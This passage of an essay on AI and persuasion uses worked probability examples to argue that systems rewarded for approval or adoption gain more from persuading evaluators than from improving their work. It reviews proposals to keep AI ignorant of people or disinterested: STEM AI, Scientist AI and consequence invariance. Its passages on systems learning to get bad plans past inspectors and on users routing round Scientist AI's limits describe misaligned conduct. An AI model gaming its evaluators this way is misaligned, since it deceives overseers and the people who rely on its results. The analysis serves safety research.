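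A system that aims for evaluators' approval has a direct reason to persuade them. Suppose an additive has a 90 per cent chance of working, and a panel of engineers who read the system's report approves 80 per cent of additives that work and 50 per cent of those that do not. The chance of approval is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. Making the additive five percentage points more likely to work would raise this to 0.785. A more persuasive report that raised both approval rates by five points would bring it to 0.82, more than three times the gain.

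The gain from a better additive is small because the panel is bad at telling good additives from bad ones. It equals the five points multiplied by 0.3, the difference between the panel's approval rates for good and bad additives. If the engineers tested the additives themselves, and approved 95 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones, the same improvement would add 0.045, and a well-written report would probably make little difference. The hurried judges in Wen's experiment were closer to the first panel, and training on approval led them to accept more wrong answers.

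Having a person write the report would not help much, because a person whose job depends on the panel has the same incentive. The company would do better to change what the panel sees or to replace the panel's opinion with a test.

Approval can also become the goal even when nobody trains a system on it. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a workshop accepted a manuscript written by an AI system, and presents it as the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal academic review. One of the institute's researchers helped build the system. Builders who treat acceptance as the milestone have a reason to keep the versions that reviewers like, and the team did choose which manuscripts to submit.

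If the goal is **adoption in the world**, the system has all the company's incentives. If it can write to carmakers, and raising uptake by five points takes no more effort than raising reliability by five points, it should write to them. A reward that counted only signed contracts would be worse, because the system could also earn it with additives that didn't work. By that measure, Diesel would have scored very well in 1897, before the licensees returned his engines.

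Persuasion is less attractive when customers test what they buy. Suppose carmakers run their own trials, and each point added to the chance that the additive works also adds a point to the chance that they adopt it. A five-point improvement in the additive then raises the chance that it both works and is adopted to 0.95 × 0.25, or 0.2375. That is a gain of 0.0575, compared with 0.045 from persuasion alone. The two gains are equal when each point of reliability adds about three-quarters of a point of uptake.

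The company's own sales engineers could approach the carmakers instead. If they raised uptake by five points, the company would gain the same 0.045 without the AI system writing to anyone. The company would lose something by relying on them only if the system were better at recruiting or much cheaper. The experiments with debaters and canvassers make this plausible for short written conversations with strangers, but a carmaker would take years to decide and would ask for samples.

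### Slow adoption

In the battery example, the battery is much less likely to be adopted than to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think something similar is true of AI in general. In 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", which will change the world gradually, as electricity did. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and convincing law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count most recent advances in generative AI as invention, with a little innovation.

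Narayanan adds in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model does not tell us whether products that use it are useful. He expects even transformative effects to arrive slowly, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of his Harvard talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do the job better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. This is only one rich hospital, but it shows that an institution can use a technology widely without handing the work over to it.

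If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that low uptake is what holds AI back, each increase in uptake is very valuable, which seems to strengthen the case for expecting AIs to become recruiters. However, much of the delay they describe does not come from reluctance. A law firm that loves its new research tool still has to find out when it makes mistakes, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors. American steel mills had similar practical delays in adopting continuous casting. Slow adoption therefore makes each increase in uptake more valuable but also harder to achieve by persuasion, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

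The comparison with earlier technologies may fail in other ways. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Recruiting is one way AI could differ. A continuous caster could not answer a mill owner's questions, but an AI system can answer a lawyer's questions at any hour and adapt to how his office works. If AI systems shorten adoption by recruiting users this way, history will be a poor guide to how long adoption takes.

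Others doubt that the people and organisations being recruited will matter less. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress, comparing this hope to the alchemists' search for a universal solvent. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the maker of a new battery will still have to deal with firms, regulators and ministries, whether through a person or a machine.

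Funders are among the institutions that still have to be persuaded when AI systems do the research. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) wrote *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The paper describes AI systems, connected to automated laboratories, that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. Nobody has to be persuaded within that cycle, but ARIA's staff decide which of these projects to fund, so someone has to make a case to them before the cycle can begin, and so far people have done this.

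### Keeping the system away from people

Some AI safety researchers have looked for ways to build systems that can do science but know little about people, or have no stake in what people do.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, made the case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people. They imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its owners test it on made-up cities, and the plans look good. They argue that this is much better evidence that the system designs good networks if it has no model of what people approve of. If it has one, the plans may look good because the system has learned what people like to see.

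Suppose, for example, that half of a system's plans are good and that inspectors pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also pass 10 per cent of the bad ones, then 45 per cent of all plans are good and pass while 5 per cent are bad and pass, so a plan that passes is 90 per cent likely to be good. Now suppose the inspectors are just as careful, but the system knows enough about what they look for to get 70 per cent of its bad plans through. Then 35 per cent of all plans are bad and pass, and a plan that passes is only about 56 per cent likely to be good.

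Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping a system ignorant of people does not remove the problem entirely. If the owners reject plans that look bad and adjust the system until its plans look better, they may end up choosing a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because the owners apply it only when they revise the system. They also warn that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small programming error could turn a system that understands people into one that manipulates them.

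In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a proposal he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that show what is happening inside it to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model would be much worse at tricking people, and Hubinger thought it might still be very valuable, for example in predicting how proteins fold. But he noted that it might build further models that did consider the outside world. It would also be no help in making other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people, so the world could gain powerful technology without learning how to control it.

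A STEM AI would leave all the recruiting to people, which might be only a small disadvantage for its owners. Hubinger discussed a different proposal, in which people study a trained model and then make the decisions themselves. He noted that there might be a market premium on human decision-makers, perhaps because other people find them easier to negotiate with.

Under Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, developers would try to make sure the system has no preference about what happens, rather than keep it ignorant. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It keeps no memory between questions. It has to understand people, including liars, because it has to predict what they do.

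Bengio and colleagues describe a system that could take part in research by suggesting experiments with a high information gain, meaning that the results should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories of why a battery wears out are equally likely, and both predict the same result, the experiment has an information gain of zero. If they predict opposite results, the experiment settles the question and gains one bit, the most possible with two theories. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The system could reach a correct answer without persuading anyone, but people would have to find its suggestions worth trying.

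A question-answering system can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer, so that its prediction leaves out the answer's own effects. A second copy of the system could then estimate the risk of harm from releasing the answer, and withhold it if that risk were too high.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. They want a training process that never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, which they call consequence invariance. They also want the system to treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as fact. It could then learn from a salesman's letter what salesmen claim, without learning to claim the same things. They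 prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and nothing in training pushes the predictor towards those.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare among all those that training could produce. The team argues for this but has not shown it in a real system. The team also sets out what the sentence-labeling step must achieve but does not provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that use the predictor.

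### Three objections

It may be too late to keep AI systems ignorant of people. The most capable models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of arguments, excuses and advertisements. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training systems in computer-generated worlds instead, but they concede that even abstract tasks contain traces of the people who set them. A transit system, for example, is designed for human passengers, and a puzzle reveals something about whoever made it.

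Garrabrant discussed this with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a conversation published by Rob Bensinger in 2021. Shah agreed that AlphaFold shows some science is possible without a model of people, but he thought a system would learn general scientific reasoning far more easily from people than from scratch. He also thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its job, so a system for physics would learn much less about them than one for marketing. He therefore thought developers could avoid much of the danger by giving AI systems physics problems rather than sales work. Garrabrant was more pessimistic about supervision. He thought people might one day be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he had no hope of telling whether a system thinking about humans meant to help or manipulate them.

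The second objection is that people need explanations. A transit plan is not much use to a city council that cannot understand why the lines run where they do. A good explainer has to work out what the listener already believes and what will change his mind, which a persuader also needs to know. Scientist AI is supposed to give reasons that a user can question in more and more detail, so it needs to know these things too.

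The developer could leave the explaining to a separate system that can't change the result, and reward that system when readers answer questions about the result correctly, rather than when they say they are convinced. This would favour explanations that teach, but it would work only where somebody already knows the answers. Mathematicians could set such questions about a formal proof, but not yet about why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

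The last objection is competition. In the battery example, if letting its AI system recruit gained a company five points of uptake, its chance of success would rise by a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.225. A rival that kept its system away from customers would have to match that gain with its own sales staff or fall behind. In a comment on the published conversation, Shah guessed that Garrabrant would admit that such incentives are hard to overcome, but reply that every plan for safe AI has some hard step. Bengio and colleagues do not think technical measures are enough either, and call for laws and international treaties.

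Any user, not only a rival, could remove the limit on Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could keep asking the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and then carry out the answers. A battery salesman could ask which of ten letters was most likely to win over a particular carmaker, and send that one. Even if the system answered honestly and had no stake in the sale, it and the salesman together would be a skilled recruiter.

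The designers also expect others to build agents around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), for instance, pairs it with an agent that might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the effects of installing it. LawZero is also working on versions that can act. Its guardrail is supposed to stop actions that are too likely to cause harm, but a misleading letter to a carmaker is unlikely to cause the kind of harm the designers have in mind, so it would get through unless somebody had decided beforehand to count misleading people as a harm.
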